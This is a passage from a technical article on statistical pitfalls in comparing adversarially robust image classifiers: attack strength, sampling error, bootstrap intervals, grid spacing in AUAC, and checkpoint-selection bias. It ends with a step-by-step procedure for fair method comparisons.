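The PGD attack overstates the robustness of Cons-AT and of PGD training by similar amounts, so the gap between them only shrinks from 1.39 points to 0.98 under AutoAttack. But the PGD attack overstates MART's robustness by 2.4 points more than that of TRADES, so MART beats TRADES by 1.47 points under PGD and loses by 0.92 under AutoAttack.

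AutoAttack can have the same problem. *Adversarial Frontiers* tested three ImageNet networks, labelled I2, I3 and I9, at an ℓ2 budget of 3. Their robust accuracy was 27.5%, 20.3% and 31.6% under AutoAttack, and 25.6%, 15.5% and 27.4% under the 12,000-pass ensemble. I9's lead over I3 barely changed, from 11.3 points to 11.9, but its lead over I2 fell from 4.1 points to 1.8.

Failures are more extreme when a defence happens to disable a particular attack. In AttackBench, FAB had an ℓ∞ optimality of 98.4% on one adversarially trained network and 0.6% on a network that obstructs gradients. One implementation of the Carlini–Wagner attack scored 0.6% on the first network and 81.4% on the second. Both attacks fooled each network on at least 99.8% of images, but where their optimality was low they used far larger perturbations than necessary. Checking that accuracy reaches zero at large budgets would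 not have exposed these failures.

Carlini and colleagues recommend combining the results of different attacks image by image. If two attacks each leave a classifier with 50% robust accuracy but succeed on slightly different sets of images, the combined figure might be 45%. They also recommend doubling the number of attack steps to check whether more attacks succeed.

An error that is the same for every method cancels in some scores but not in others. In the invented example of two methods, if an attack overstates every robust accuracy by 2 points, the integrated gap stays at 5.0. But the dominated areas, measured from the reference point (80, 35), rise from 130 to 150 for method 1 and from 176 to 200 for method 2. Method 2 gains more because its frontier extends further to the right.

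*Adversarial Frontiers* suggests a way to save computation when testing a new classifier against an established one. If the new classifier's 4,000-pass curve is below the established one's 12,000-pass curve, the evaluator can reject the new classifier, because more passes can only lower its curve. But the established classifier's curve is also an upper bound, so rejection is safe only if the gap exceeds that curve's remaining error. In the paper's example, the two classifiers have 36.0% and 66.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, which leaves a wide margin.

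### Test images and training runs

If a classifier's true robust accuracy is R, its measured accuracy on N randomly chosen images has a standard error of

√(R(1 − R)/N)

For R = 50% and N = 10,000, the standard error is 0.5 points, so a 95% interval extends about 1 point either way. With 1,000 images, as in *Adversarial Frontiers*, the standard error is 1.6 points.

Clean and robust accuracy are measured on the same images, so their sampling errors are correlated. A classifier with 85% clean and 50% robust accuracy gets 50% of images right both with and without the attack, 35% right only without it, and 15% wrong in both cases. On 10,000 images, the standard error of the sum of the two accuracies is 0.73 percentage points. Treating them as independent would understate it as 0.61.

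When two classifiers each have about 50% robust accuracy on separate sets of 10,000 images, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.71 points. Testing both on the same images usually gives a smaller error, because a hard image tends to count against both. Let b be the share of images that only the first classifier gets right under attack, and c the share that only the second does. The difference is b − c, with a standard error of

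√((b + c − (b − c)²)/N)

If b is 3.25% and c is 2.75%, the difference is 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.24. That lead is about two standard errors in this paired comparison, but only 0.7 in an unpaired one. The paired calculation requires results for each image, which a table of average accuracies does not contain.

This standard error applies to two particular trained networks. A claim about training methods must also allow for variation between training runs. If the standard deviation between runs is s₁ for one method and s₂ for the other, and each has n runs, training contributes a standard error of √((s₁² + s₂²)/n) to the difference. Wang and colleagues report averages and spreads over three runs. Assuming that the spreads are standard deviations, the AutoAttack results for their better method and the best of four baselines are:

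| | Lead over best baseline | Standard error from training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 1.05 | 0.08 |

With three runs per method, a difference must exceed about 2.8 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5% level. Only the last two leads do, even before counting the error from the choice of test images. An unpaired comparison on 10,000 images would add a standard error of about 0.6 points to each. A paired comparison might well confirm both leads, but it requires more data than the published averages.

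Some gaps between published methods are smaller still. The same paper compares leading methods on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, and the top three have robust accuracies of 51.65%, 50.75% and 50.72%. The 0.90-point gap between first and second may be real, but the 0.03-point gap between second and third amounts to three test images.

### Intervals for areas, gaps and distances

The area under an accuracy–perturbation curve is the mean of the images' distances, capped at the upper limit, so its standard error from the choice of images is the standard deviation of those capped distances divided by √N. If 10,000 images had the same spread of distances as the five-image example, the standard error would be 0.054/255. AUAC, the average accuracy up to the limit, is the area divided by that limit, so with a limit of 16/255 its standard error would be 0.34 percentage points.

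Integrated gaps and distances from fitted curves have no such simple formula, but the bootstrap works for both. It treats the available data as a stand-in for the population, draws new samples from them and recalculates the score each time:

1. Draw N test images with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Use the same draw for every classifier, and keep each image's clean and attacked results together.
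2. For each setting of each method, draw training runs with replacement from those available.
3. For a distance from a reference curve, also draw the published models with replacement.
4. Recalculate the accuracies, remove dominated points if the score requires it, refit the curves and compute the difference in score between the methods.
5. Repeat about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

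An integrated gap should be computed over the same range of clean accuracy in every repetition, or the results will measure slightly different quantities. Refitting matters because errors in clean accuracy also change the vertical gap. At the steep end of the TRADES curve, an error of 0.2 points in clean accuracy changes the gap by more than 1.2 points.

The bootstrap is less reliable when there are few training runs. With three runs, there are only ten different draws, and the bootstrap standard deviation of the mean is about 18% too small on average. The best remedy is more runs.

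Reference curves may depend on even fewer data. When the 22 published models behind ARDist's CIFAR-10 curve are resampled with replacement, the four at the right-hand end together fill at most one of the 22 places in about 7% of resamples. This leaves the curve with almost no data around ARREST's clean accuracy. The published models are also not a random sample, so the interval mainly shows how much the score depends on individual models, not how the curve will change as new models are published.

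Resampling does not correct for a weak attack. If PGD overstates MART's robustness, it does so in nearly every bootstrap sample, so the confidence interval will be narrow but centred on the wrong value.

### Grid spacing

When the curve comes from a fixed-budget attack, the trapezoid rule overstates the area wherever the curve flattens out as the budget grows. Suppose a classifier's accuracy is 90% on clean images and falls exponentially, as 0.9·e^(−ε/8) with ε in units of 1/255. Its true AUAC up to 16/255 is 38.9%. The trapezoid rule gives:

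| Spacing between budgets | AUAC | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 42.1% | 3.2 points |
| 4/255 | 39.7% | 0.8 points |
| 2/255 | 39.1% | 0.2 points |

For a smooth curve, halving the spacing reduces the error to about a quarter. A second classifier whose accuracy falls in a straight line from 60% to 20% has an AUAC of exactly 40% at any spacing. Its true AUAC is higher than the first classifier's, but its estimated AUAC is 2.1 points lower when the grid spacing is 8/255.

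The same effect may slightly lower AutoAttack's optimality in *Adversarial Frontiers*, because the paper uses a grid of budgets for AutoAttack's curves but not for the ensembles'.

### Choosing checkpoints and settings on the test set

Picking the best of several noisy results favours those that are too high by chance. If 20 checkpoints are equally robust and their measured accuracies vary independently around the true value, the highest is on average 1.87 standard deviations too high. If any two checkpoints disagree on 6% of images under attack, as in the paired example, the best of the 20 would be about 0.3 points too high on 10,000 images and about 1 point on 1,000. Successive checkpoints probably disagree less, which would reduce the bias.

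Wang and colleagues keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under 10-step PGD in each run. They do not mention separate validation images when describing their set-up, so they may have chosen checkpoints on the test set. That would bias the results, and a bias of a few tenths of a point would be as large as most of the leads in the table above. The bias would partly cancel in comparisons between methods if every method had the same number of checkpoints and the same selection rule.

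Frontiers are especially prone to this bias because they keep the best points on both measures. Suppose two checkpoints both have a true operating point of (85, 50), but they score (85.2, 49.8) and (84.8, 50.2) on the test set. The errors average to zero, but both points stay on the frontier because neither dominates the other. The staircase area from the reference point (80, 35) is then 78.9 instead of the true 75. The bias grows as researchers add checkpoints, even if those checkpoints offer no new trade-offs.

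Researchers can avoid most of this bias by choosing the frontier's members on validation images and measuring only those members on the test set. Bootstrapping a frontier chosen on the test set does not help, because every repetition starts from the same lucky results and selects the best points again.

### A procedure for comparing two methods

1. Before testing, fix the score, its limits or reference point, and the number of settings and checkpoints for each method.
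2. Train several runs at each setting, and use validation images to choose checkpoints and settings.
3. Attack every classifier with several different kinds of attack, and keep the strongest result for each image. Double the number of steps, and continue if the difference between the methods changes noticeably.
4. Save the clean and attacked results for each test image, and compare the methods on the same images.
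5. Bootstrap images, runs and any reference models together to get an interval for the difference in score.
6. Halve the grid spacing, or add a setting in the widest gap on a trade-off curve, and check whether the difference changes.
7. Treat the methods as tied if the interval includes zero, or if a stronger attack or finer grid changes the difference by about as much as the difference itself.
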